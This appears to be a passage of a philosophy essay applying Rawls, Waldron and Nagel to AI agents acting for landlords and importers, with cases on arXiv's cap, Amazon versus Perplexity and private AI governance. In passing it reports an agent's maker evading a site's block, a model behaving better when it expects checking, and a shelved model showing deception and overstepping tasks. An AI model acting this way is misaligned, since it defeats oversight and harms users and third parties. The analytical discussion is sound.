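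These objections rule out an agent that enforces its own reading of every law, but they are weaker against one that doesn't propose schemes like the key fee unprompted. "Get me a good price" is not an instruction to look for gaps in the housing code, so the landlord loses no authority if the agent doesn't exploit them. If he asks for the fee himself, the agent can warn him that it seems to defeat the cap and that a court might cancel it. If the law clearly allows the fee, the decision should be his, though the agent should still refuse to disguise it from the tenant or the city.

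## The duty to support just institutions

An agent can respect both the wording and the purpose of the housing code and still weaken the city that enforces it. Suppose the council proposes to ban key fees and invites comments. A landlord's agent could submit 50,000 comments, each worded differently. The division of moral labor lets the landlord favor himself, but it also assumes that the council can write its rules. Rawls's natural duty of justice, a principle for individuals, bears on this.

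### What the duty requires

The duty requires people to comply with the just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to do their share in them. Where just institutions are missing, people must help to establish them, at least when this requires little sacrifice. Like the duty not to be cruel, this duty is natural, meaning that people have it whether or not they ever agreed to anything. Rawls uses "obligations" for requirements that come from voluntary acts, such as making a promise, taking office or accepting the benefits of a just arrangement. People who have done well under a just system are therefore likely to have obligations to it as well as the natural duty.

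Rawls tests principles by asking whether people would choose them without knowing their place in society. He thinks such people would not choose utilitarianism for individuals together with his two principles for institutions, because a legislator might then have to vote for two different taxes, one that does most for the worst-off and one that produces the most satisfaction overall. He also thinks they would not limit the duty to support just institutions to those who consent, because citizens would then wonder which of their neighbors were bound, and the state might have to rely more on force.

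Even a good constitution produces some unjust laws, so in a nearly just society the duty normally requires people to comply with them, within limits. A landlord who thinks the deposit cap is unjust may campaign against it but has to comply in the meantime.

### Why partial people need it

The division of moral labor depends on conditions that include people obeying the rules and repairing them. The first part of the duty covers obedience, and the second covers some of the repair.

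Suppose every extra dollar for the housing court is worth $3 to the city's 1,000 landlords together, because disputes end sooner. Each landlord gets back about 0.3 cents from each dollar he pays. If he considers only his own interests, he will try not to pay, although all the landlords would gain if they all paid. Rawls distinguishes this temptation from a second one, which affects people who are willing to do their share but suspect that others are shirking. He gives the example of disarmament agreements, where fear can keep people hostile even if they are just.

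A state can deal with the first temptation by making everyone pay, and Rawls thought the second would then disappear too, at least in a well-ordered society. But someone has to vote for the tax, and Nagel doubted that acquisitive people would. Landlords who only exploit the rules also have no reason to report gaps they profit from, so the rules get worse as circumstances change. The duty is much less demanding than Cohen's ethos. Under it, the surgeon may work three days a week when her taxes rise, but she may not cheat the tax office or help to cripple it.

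### Simmons's objection and Waldron's reply

A. John Simmons asked what it means for an institution to "apply to" someone. In his example, some people in Montana found an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which uses members' dues to circulate papers and pay unemployment benefits, and does so fairly. The Institute then expands eastward and sends Simmons a bill. He is a philosopher, so in a weak sense it applies to him, but he denies that he has to pay. If the Institute applies only to people who joined or took its benefits, however, the duty to support it is no longer a natural duty. Ronald Dworkin raised the related difficulty that a duty to support just institutions in general doesn't explain why Britons owe anything special to Britain's institutions.

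Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, answers that a principle of justice can have a limited range. A father who divides a cake equally among his five children does not wrong the boy next door, who may have had cake at home. Similarly, New Zealanders are insiders to their country's tax and welfare systems because those systems exist partly to do justice to their claims. Insiders must take no more than their share and accept the institution's rulings on what that share is, while outsiders have only a duty not to undermine the institution.

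That last duty explains a judgment that consent can't. In 1985 French agents blew up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor, and French officials then obstructed the investigation. Many people would say the obstruction was a further wrong, although the officials had never agreed to obey New Zealand's courts and had probably gained little from them.

Waldron's reason for limiting the range comes from Kant. People who live side by side will come into conflict over land and goods, so they have to settle those conflicts first, without waiting for a scheme that covers the whole world. An institution has a claim on them if it is just, able to do the job, and legitimate, meaning there is good reason to support it over any rival. That reason can be popular support or the fact that the institution is already established and unchallenged. The Institute has no such claim because justice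 doesn't require anyone to pay for philosophers' benefits. A similar institute for the homeless might have one, and Waldron accepts that people who never joined it might then have to send a check.

Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* suggest that Simmons could respond that states wrote these limited principles themselves and then appointed themselves to administer them, much as the Institute did. This is a fair point about where borders happen to run, but neighbors would have conflicts to settle even if no state had drawn a border. The response also leaves the duty of outsiders intact, and that duty may matter more for AI agents. A property fund on another continent can direct an agent at a city whose laws its owners have never lived under, and they must not sabotage that city's courts.

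### Two ways to overload an institution

If the council's staff spend three minutes on each of the 50,000 comments, they need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. An agent that signs the comments with the names of invented tenants is lying. But if every comment carries the landlord's name and no rule limits how many he may send, he has complied with the law. Any objection then has to rest on his duty to support the institution or on Waldron's ban on undermining it.

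A large volume of submissions can be legitimate. If 50,000 real tenants each asked an agent to help word a complaint, the staff would face the same 2,500 hours of work, but they would learn what tenants think. A better test than volume is whether the principal's plan would still work if the institution had unlimited staff. The tenants' plan would work better, while the landlord's would fail because 50,000 versions of one argument are no more persuasive than one, and he gains only by causing delay or making one person look like many.

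Suppose the housing court can decide 100 cases a week and receives 95. A property firm's agent then starts filing another 20 a week over small unpaid charges. The backlog grows by 15 cases a week, so after a year 780 are waiting and a new case takes almost eight weeks to reach a judge. A tenant who needs her old deposit to pay for her next apartment may not be able to wait that long.

The firm's plan fails the test if it expects to lose most of these cases and files them because tenants will pay $100 to avoid the wait, but it passes if the claims are good. The court exists to hear such claims, and a duty to drop them would penalize people for having been wronged. The firm should still agree to combine similar claims in one hearing, which is a small burden, and it would have weak grounds for opposing a tax that paid for another judge.

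### The cap on submissions to arXiv

People can also overload an institution without meaning to. Researchers share papers on arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, before journals publish them, and volunteers check the submissions. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators restrained people who far exceeded it. AI has put that limit in doubt. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time.

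The server lets authors use AI if they disclose it and the work meets its standards, but many recent papers did not meet these conditions. Some authors also cut one study into several thin articles. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, while other people's papers wait for days or weeks (quoted in Gault 2026). Under Rawls's principle of fairness, this is wrong because people should not gain from the cooperative work of others, here volunteer moderators, without doing their own fair share.

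The cap was the latest in a series of restrictions. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, and in May the server announced year-long bans for people who submit AI "slop". Such rules also burden careful researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much enters the record each month now depends on volunteers' available time rather than on how much science people are doing, and that rejected papers count toward the limit.

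The cap is also easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors do the submitting. A team of ten could submit twenty papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4 percent more than in September. One month is weak evidence that the cap failed, since it may have stopped the most prolific authors while many others submitted one paper each. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. For now, a researcher with three good papers has to hold one back because other people sent the moderators too many.

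### Lobbying and the charge of regulatory capture

In the third case, the landlord asks his agent to persuade the council to exempt large buildings from the ban on key fees. This plan would work even if the council had unlimited staff, because it relies on persuasion, and the council needs to know what the ban would cost. The duty doesn't require the landlord to keep quiet about his interests.

Rawls's natural duty of mutual respect limits how the landlord may argue for an exemption from the fee ban. It requires people to give reasons in good faith when they materially affect others' interests, and the reasons must rest on a conception of justice that both sides could accept. "The ban would cost me money" is not enough, but "large buildings spend the fee on security" might be, if it is true. The agent may therefore write the strongest honest case, but it should not invent a study or hide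 who is behind the campaign. It should not refuse merely because it thinks the exemption is unjust, since people disagree about that in good faith and refusing would make a political decision for its principal. A landlord who himself believes the exemption is unjust, and lobbies for it anyway, violates the duty.

AI companies lobby over the rules for their own industry. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported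 in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit.

Outsiders can't see a company's motives for proposing required testing, but they can ask who would pay for it. If the testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half the revenue of one that takes in $40 million. Even a sincere proposal could therefore protect large companies from smaller competitors. A large company could answer the charge of self-interest by supporting an exemption for small developers or public funding for their tests.

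Support for a provision is better evidence of sincerity when the provision hurts the supporter. A government power to block training would mainly restrict companies that train the most powerful models, including Anthropic. The waiting period is harder to interpret because, if every company has to wait 90 days at the same stage, one with a four-month lead loses time but keeps its lead. The employees' letter is somewhat harder to explain by self-interest, since slower development could reduce the value of any shares they own, although it could also protect their employers from new rivals.

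People have a duty to support just institutions, and a just rule may also benefit its supporters, so proof of self-interest would not show that the law is bad. Sacks's charge does give legislators good reason to examine the law's thresholds and costs closely and to write those parts themselves.

### Who holds the duty

A landlord who hires an agent, human or artificial, still has a natural duty to support just institutions. If he tells an AI agent to stop the ban by any legal means, and it submits a large number of comments that he could have foreseen, he is responsible for them. But he may not know how many it sent, or what other landlords' agents are doing. Suppose 500 landlords each let the same model file one doubtful claim a month. Each landlord does little harm alone, but together they add about 115 cases a week to a court that can decide 100 a week.

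The developer is better placed to notice the pattern, and can change the model's defaults for all 500. It also has obligations under the principle of fairness, because it relies on courts to enforce its contracts. A default against doubtful claims would partly solve the problem of trust, because a landlord who held back would know that others with the same model were probably holding back too. He would not know whether landlords with a different model were doing the same, so the city may still need a rule.

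Rawls says that natural duties hold between people as equal moral persons, so on his view the agent itself has the duty only if it is a person in this sense. An agent that isn't can still behave as the duty requires, but it is then the means by which its developer or principal fulfills their own duty.

### Whether an AI system could have a sense of justice

In his later book *Political Liberalism*, Rawls counts someone as a person if they have two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If so, an AI system without sentience could in principle be a person, and the natural duty of justice would presumably apply to it.

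They don't think today's agents qualify, or that later ones will develop the two powers on their own. Developers would probably have to build the powers in. The powers also have to persist, because a person exercises them over a whole life, so a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes to settle one lease is a poor candidate.

One objection is that an AI system's moral standing depends on whether it can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that people owe one another much more than the management of pleasure and pain, and would owe artificial persons more than that too. Critics could add a sentience requirement to Rawls's account or abandon it, as Lazar once briefly proposed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar now tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons but rethink what humans and artificial persons would owe one another. They reject identical treatment because artificial persons would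 differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to survive and why they cooperate.

The last difference creates a problem for Rawls's argument about stability, which relies on citizens knowing that others have an effective sense of justice. Some models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, seem to behave better when they expect someone to check. This suggests that good conduct in tests would be weak evidence of a sense of justice. It doesn't show that no AI system could have one, since people also behave better when they expect someone to check.

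A system with both powers would also make an awkward agent, because its conception of the good would give it aims that might conflict with the landlord's, and it could demand justice for itself. A developer who wants an agent that won't jam the housing court can train it not to file sham claims, without creating a person. If the agent files them anyway, the city can hold the landlord and the developer responsible.

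## Developer policies and platform rules in place of public institutions

A developer that learns a landlord has ordered sham court filings can ban such filings in its usage policy and suspend him the same day, without waiting for the city to act. The rental site can also close his account. Because legislatures are slow and investigators are few, it is tempting to rely on private rules for work that the division of moral labor gives to public institutions.

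That work has six requirements, which the table compares with three kinds of private rule.

| Requirement | Developer's usage policy | Marketplace's terms | Payment standard for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds everyone | Only the developer's customers | Only the marketplace's users | Only companies that adopt it |
| Public | The text is, but few decisions are | The text is, but few decisions are | The text usually is |
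| Protects people outside the contract | Where it bans harm to them | Where the marketplace chooses to | Very little |
| Open to challenge | By customers, mostly to the developer | By account holders, to the marketplace or in court | By companies that help write it |
| Impartially enforced | The developer loses income when it suspends a customer | The marketplace may compete with those it regulates | Each company checks its own transactions |
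| Corrects distributions over time | No | No | No |

Usage policies work through contracts between a developer and its customers. If a policy bans defrauding rental applicants, a landlord who invents a rival bidder may lose his account. The applicant he deceived can report him, but because she is not a party to the contract, she usually has no claim under the policy if the developer does nothing.

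Payment standards address the narrower problem of proving that a buyer approved a payment. ChatGPT Wallet pays only once the buyer approves, and a payment standard can turn that approval into a record that a shop or bank can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digital "mandates" that the buyer signs. Such a record can prove that the tenant authorized a $1,900 deposit, but not that the deposit was legal.

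In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that without public rules, design choices like those in the Model Context Protocol "become de facto governance". Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 to connect AI models to outside data and tools. The first version had no built-in way to check what an agent was authorized to do. Later versions added one but left it optional, and developers have used it unevenly.

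No private rule in the table functions as a tax. Suppose the rental site charged landlords 2 percent of the rent and gave the money to the poorest tenants. An apartment renting for $1,900 a month would bring in $456 a year, and 10,000 such leases would raise $4.56 million. But a landlord could avoid the charge by listing on another site. If the city imposed the same charge, he would owe it wherever he listed, because he can't move the building.

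Customers can leave a developer too. A landlord who loses access to one model can pay for another or run an open-weight model himself. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power.

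### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A dispute over shopping agents shows how far a large company can enforce its own rules. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop on Amazon. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the browser runs on the shopper's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

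Amazon wanted agents to act openly in its store and told Perplexity that Comet was not allowed there. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. Perplexity answered that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers. It had also criticized "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" shoppers with, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

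In March 2026 Amazon won a federal court order that barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there (Ticong, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold a week later and threw it out on August 4. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

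The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges reasoned that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court also worried that Amazon's reading of the act could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for using an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's finding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

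The narrow ruling did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and the court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" agents that misbehave (quoted in MLex, 2026). The court left its decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

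### Who decides which agents may shop

Amazon had already begun to use its contract against another company, Meta. On September 20, days after Meta launched an agent called Muse, Amazon blocked it. Shoppers who had sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Website owners can also publish a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. But the file identifies visitors by name, and Muse provided no name to list, according to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

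The August ruling may not protect Muse. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, whereas Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Amazon could argue that Meta itself is accessing its store. Until a court decides, Amazon can block any agent it detects, and shoppers can either accept this or shop elsewhere.

Amazon objects that Meta's agent, Muse, doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, although Meta says the agent can't see their passwords. A store should be able to refuse an agent that puts its customers' accounts at risk. Amazon also has a financial reason to refuse agents, because one that goes straight to the best offer may ignore the ads. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, around a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

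A rule written only for security would allow an agent that identified itself and protected passwords, even if it ignored every ad. But Amazon's spokesperson said that agents should also "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", which would let Amazon refuse a safe agent. She compared agents to delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's wishes. But a restaurant that turns away an app mostly affects its own sales, whereas Amazon also decides for the independent sellers in its store, some of whom might do better with agents that ignore advertising.

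The dispute also shows the limits of private enforcement. Amazon could block Muse within days, while its lawsuit against Perplexity had already taken ten months. But Perplexity got around Amazon's earlier barrier in a day, and Amazon then had to turn to a public court. Contract law may push the risk onto shoppers. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could sue the users themselves. He worries that people could accidentally incur serious legal liability if more sites set up barriers by contract. But he recognizes that website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors, and he expects no easy answer.

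### When the rule-maker profits from the agent's choices

Amazon has an even more direct interest in the outcome when the agent is its own. Its Buy for Me feature, introduced in April 2025, buys products from competing websites for users while they stay in the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of an agent called Alexa for Shopping. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations.

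Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem, and it can arise without anyone breaking a rule. In their example, the agent buys an item for $450 instead of $425. If the more expensive seller pays the agent's developer 5 percent, the user loses $25 and the developer gains $22.50. Over a million such purchases, users lose $25 million. The agent has still followed its instructions, because the developer wrote the rule for choosing between sellers.

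A notice that the developer "may earn commissions" would not help much, because the user still wouldn't know about the cheaper offer. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the law to treat developers, and the companies that deploy their models, as fiduciaries, particularly in high-stakes areas such as finance and health. A fiduciary must act in the user's best interests within the task she has delegated and disclose any conflicts of interest. The Federal Trade Commission might treat hidden steering as an unfair practice under its existing powers, but its cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would ban agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense.

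A duty of loyalty seems a good remedy for the user, but it does not protect anyone else. A perfectly loyal agent for a landlord would bargain only for the landlord, and the tenant would still depend on other rules. It is also hard to say what loyalty requires of a developer that supplies the agents on both sides of a lease. A law firm usually may not represent both parties to a negotiation. Separate copies of a model might keep each side's secrets, but the developer would still have written the defaults for both.

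### Restraint and control inside the developers

Developers do sometimes restrain themselves at a cost. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Either fault could harm a tenant, for example if her agent signed a lease she had only asked it to read.

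OpenAI stopped the model before any customer could use it. A regulator would have needed access to an unreleased product and a standard to judge it by, and would probably have had to give the company a hearing. Stopping it is the best kind of evidence for private rules, since delay is expensive in a competitive market. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as failure. A tenant had no way to hold the company to that standard or argue for a stricter one.

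Whether such restraint lasts depends on who controls the company. Shareholders don't usually vote on usage policies, but they normally elect the directors, who appoint the managers who write them. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public describes a different arrangement, which Fortune explained in an article on the company's dual-class share structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the vote.

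Public investors therefore can't force Anthropic to relax its rules for customers who pay well, even if they all vote together. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which reduces what they stand to gain from looser rules. They keep the vote when they give the equity away, and their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

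This protects the people who write the rules from one kind of pressure without making them answerable to the people the rules affect. Judges are also hard to remove, but they apply law that a legislature wrote, and higher courts can reverse their rulings. If Anthropic's founders and trustees take a lenient view of landlords' agents, tenants cannot vote them out or appeal to a higher body within the company.

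### A proposal for publicly authorized private rules

Dean Ball's proposal would keep much of the speed of private rules and add some public control. The government would authorize private bodies to oversee AI developers. Developers could choose to join one, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, they would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models.

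Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. Developers update their models almost weekly, and some legal thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models because legislators had defined the most advanced AI by how earlier models worked. He favors overseeing companies instead of particular models, and letting several private bodies compete so that people could compare different approaches. These bodies could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

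A developer would join if the protection is worth more than it costs to meet the standard. Suppose it expects to pay $30 million a year in damages for customers' misuse, and meeting the standard costs $20 million a year. Joining saves it $10 million. If courts rarely held developers liable and it expected to pay only $5 million, it would stay out. The private bodies therefore depend on the threat of liability in public courts, and the scheme would be weakest where courts rarely impose it.

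People harmed by misuse would also give up payments from the developer. They could still sue the customer who misused the model, but he may be hard to find or unable to pay. In that case, they would lose $30 million a year, and the standard would have to prevent more than that much harm each year to leave them better off as a group. Even then, anyone who is still harmed may get nothing.

Competition between the bodies could weaken their standards. If one body's standard costs $20 million a year to meet, another's costs $5 million, and both bring the same protection, a developer saves $15 million a year by choosing the easier one. Ball anticipates such a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. These would have to let the government withdraw a lax body's authorization, and officials would need enough expertise to recognize laxity. The scheme could reduce the government's technical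 work, but the government would still have to evaluate the bodies themselves.

The scheme would do little for the tenant because Ball designed it mainly for grave harms, such as physical injury and the loss of property through fraud or cyberattacks. It would not cover civil rights or consumer protection law unless legislators added them, so the tenant could still sue over discrimination, but nobody would check how the landlord's agent bargains.

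### When public backing would be enough

Private rules are most useful when the government sets the aim and a private company does a limited part of the work. Suppose a city bans false claims about rival applicants for a rental and lets rental sites hear complaints first. A site has the messages and can check within a day whether the other applicant existed. If it settles 900 of 1,000 complaints, the housing court hears only the remaining 100.

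A tenant would have good reason to accept the site's decisions only if several conditions held. The ban must also cover landlords who use other sites or open-weight models, or the worst landlords will switch to those. The tenant needs the right to complain even though she never signed the landlord's contract, and the right to take the case to court if she loses. Because landlords pay the site, someone who doesn't work for it should check a sample of the 900 cases it settled. The city must also be able to take back the job of deciding these cases.

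The same approach would give Amazon less power than it claims but more than Perplexity wanted. The law could let a marketplace require agents to identify themselves and protect passwords, as long as its own agent met the same standard in other companies' stores. Amazon would have to give reasons for turning an agent away, and the agent's developer could appeal to someone outside Amazon. Warner's draft bill would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agent providers, and that registry could supply the standard. But shoppers would gain little from it if Amazon could still refuse a registered provider's agent for skipping the ads.

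*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and proposes treating some AI systems as separate actors alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. Its aim of spreading power is sensible, but a fourth actor would confuse matters here because Perplexity, not Comet, gained from Comet's access to Amazon's store. A rule about access therefore has to bind the company.

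## Partial agents where background institutions are missing

Amazon and Perplexity could take their dispute to a federal court. Elsewhere, a company's agent may bargain with people who have no effective court to turn to, and there may be no government able to correct the overall result. If people are permitted to favor themselves only because institutions look after everyone else, then where those institutions are missing, that permission either lapses or needs a different justification.

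Suppose a coffee importer in Hamburg buys beans from 2,000 small farmers through an agent built on an American company's model. The farmers' country has no law on AI, and its courts take years to decide a case. Each farmer sells 500 kilos a year. The importer would pay up to $4.00 a kilo, but the farmers will take as little as $2.60 because they have to repay a moneylender by the end of the week and have no other buyer. The agent messages them one at a time and settles at $2.70. With cheap credit, a second buyer and a court that enforced contracts, they could hold out for about $3.20. The extra $0.50 a kilo would be worth $250 a year to each farmer and $500,000 to all of them together.

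### Nagel on justice without a shared state

The farmers have no working state of their own and share no state with the importer. Nagel thinks the lack of a shared state largely settles how much the importer owes them. *El problema de la justicia global* (Nagel 2015), the Spanish version of his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice", starts from Hobbes's claim that justice needs a sovereign. Fair institutions require huge numbers of people to coordinate their conduct, and nobody can count on the others unless some authority sets and enforces the rules. Nagel thinks this holds even among people who sincerely want to live on fair terms, since a few defectors can unsettle the arrangement.

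Cosmopolitans accept much of this and regret it. They think everyone owes everyone else fairness, so the lack of a world authority leaves a moral demand unmet. Nagel finds the choice difficult but leans toward what he calls the political conception, on which the demand for social and economic equality doesn't arise until people share a state. A state forces its members to obey its rules and also makes those rules in their name. The members are therefore partly responsible for the inequalities the rules produce. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) quotes his conclusion that each has "standing to ask why we should accept them". Nagel thinks a foreigner turned away at the border has no such standing, because nobody asks her to accept the immigration law as her own.

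Nagel doesn't think trade between countries creates full duties of distributive justice. He compares his relation to the Brazilian who grows his coffee with his relation to the Californian who picks his lettuce. Contracts within one country can belong to a just system because they are made under that country's tax and property laws. Trade agreements between countries are "pure" contracts, with no such system to make their results just, and he thinks dealings with workers abroad are in much the same position. He considers a sliding scale, on which trading partners would owe one another a diluted form of distributive justice, but finds it less plausible than either of the two main views.

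This defense of partiality differs from the one in *Equality and Partiality*, which relied on taxes to meet the impartial demand. Nobody has met that demand on the importer's behalf, but on Nagel's later view the importer may still favor himself, because no demand for equality applies beyond the state. Nagel attributes the older reasoning to his cosmopolitan opponents, who he says could let countries put their own citizens first, but only within a global system that kept this from causing large-scale injustice.

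Everyone still has to respect basic human rights and to rescue people from extreme need when this doesn't seriously sacrifice their own aims. A state that actively helps an unjust regime survive commits a secondary offense against justice. States should also bargain with each other more humanely, and Nagel calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidize their own farmers when this shuts out produce from poor countries. So the importer would have to help if $2.70 a kilo left the farmers' children hungry, but he would owe them nothing further on grounds of equality if it left them poor and fed.

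### What the critics dispute

If people may demand equality only from a state that acts in their name, a harsher state seems to owe its subjects less. Participants in the class at Pomona College wondered whether the case for equality would be weaker under a monarchy than in a democracy. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, calls this implication perverse, because a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by relying on force alone. Nagel had argued that even colonial governments rule in their subjects' name in some sense, since they expect their subjects to uphold the law and claim to serve their subjects' interests. Abizadeh replies that broadening the condition doesn't help, because it must still exclude some cases of rule by force alone, or it adds nothing to the condition that people are coerced.

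The objection seems right, but it does little to help the farmers. Germany, not the importer, coerces them by keeping them out when they could earn far more there, so their complaint about coercion is against Germany.

Abizadeh's other argument applies more directly to the coffee example. Rawls applied his principles to the basic structure, and many readers inferred that people without a common basic structure owe one another no distributive justice. Abizadeh thinks they confuse the site of justice, which is what its principles apply to, with its scope, which is who has claims on one another. Justice might require a basic structure as a precondition, as a divorce requires a marriage, in which case people without one have no such claims. Or it might require one as a means, as a cure requires medicine, in which case they have those claims even without one. In Rawls's erosion argument, the basic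 structure is a means, because institutions are needed to keep bargains fair. If people already deal with one another and lack such a structure, they have a reason to create one, or the next best thing if they can't.

Brian Barry held that trade by itself raises only the question of whether each side gets a fair return. Abizadeh replies that this ignores the erosion argument. A farmer who has to pay a moneylender by Friday may be getting the going rate at $2.70, but that rate is low partly because so many farmers face the same deadline.

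Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel take a position between Nagel and the cosmopolitans. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No Justice Outside the State?"), they reply that some international bodies already make rules for people directly. Their main example is the World Trade Organization. A government can formally refuse to join, but its people would lose access to world markets, so "opting out is not a real option" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, 2013). Cohen and Sabel conclude that such bodies owe people "inclusion", which requires more than humanitarian aid but less than equality. According to the encyclopedia entry, condemning a trade body that harms poor countries may not require a new distributive standard, since the body could stop harming them. On either view, the complaint is about how negotiators write trade rules, so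 it doesn't settle what the importer should pay for a kilo of beans.

Much of this debate was about whether a global basic structure exists. Miriam Ronzoni, who had argued that institutions can be just only if they respond to the society around them, admitted that her account couldn't prove that such a structure exists. In *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice* (2009), she therefore asks instead whether conditions call for one, as they may when people or states bargain from very unequal positions. Her possible examples are tax competition, escalating tariffs and companies that relocate.

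The coffee trade could involve all three. Suppose the farmers' government wants to hire more judges and taxes coffee exports at 5 cents a kilo. The tax would raise $50,000 from these sales. But an agent that can collect quotes from six countries in an afternoon might move the whole order to a neighboring country, and the farmers' country would lose $2.7 million in sales. Its neighbors have the same reason not to tax. If importing countries also charge a tariff on roasted coffee but not on raw beans, the farmers' country will find it harder to build a roasting industry that could pay for the judges. Institutions can therefore remain missing even when every government wants them, and agents that make it easier to switch suppliers could make this worse.

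Nagel would answer that people have no duty to enter relationships that create duties of equality, just as nobody has a duty to marry. But he thinks everyone has a duty to help create some state that secures peace and basic rights, and he allows that someone with his view could accept a secondary duty to promote just institutions in countries without them. He and his critics can therefore agree that the farmers' country should have working courts. They disagree about whether justice also requires an authority above both countries that could, for example, stop them from undercutting each other's tax rates.

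### Four answers for the coffee importer

The importer has to decide what to pay this year, before anyone builds anything. The table gives four answers, with invented costs.

| Answer | What the importer does | Extra cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Partiality stays permitted | Pays $2.70 and keeps the agreement | None |
| Take on the impartial duties directly | Spends money wherever it does most for the worst-off | No fixed limit |
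| Help build the missing institutions | Pays $2.70 and funds a farmers' cooperative | $100,000 |
| Act as just institutions would require | Pays about $3.20 | $500,000 |

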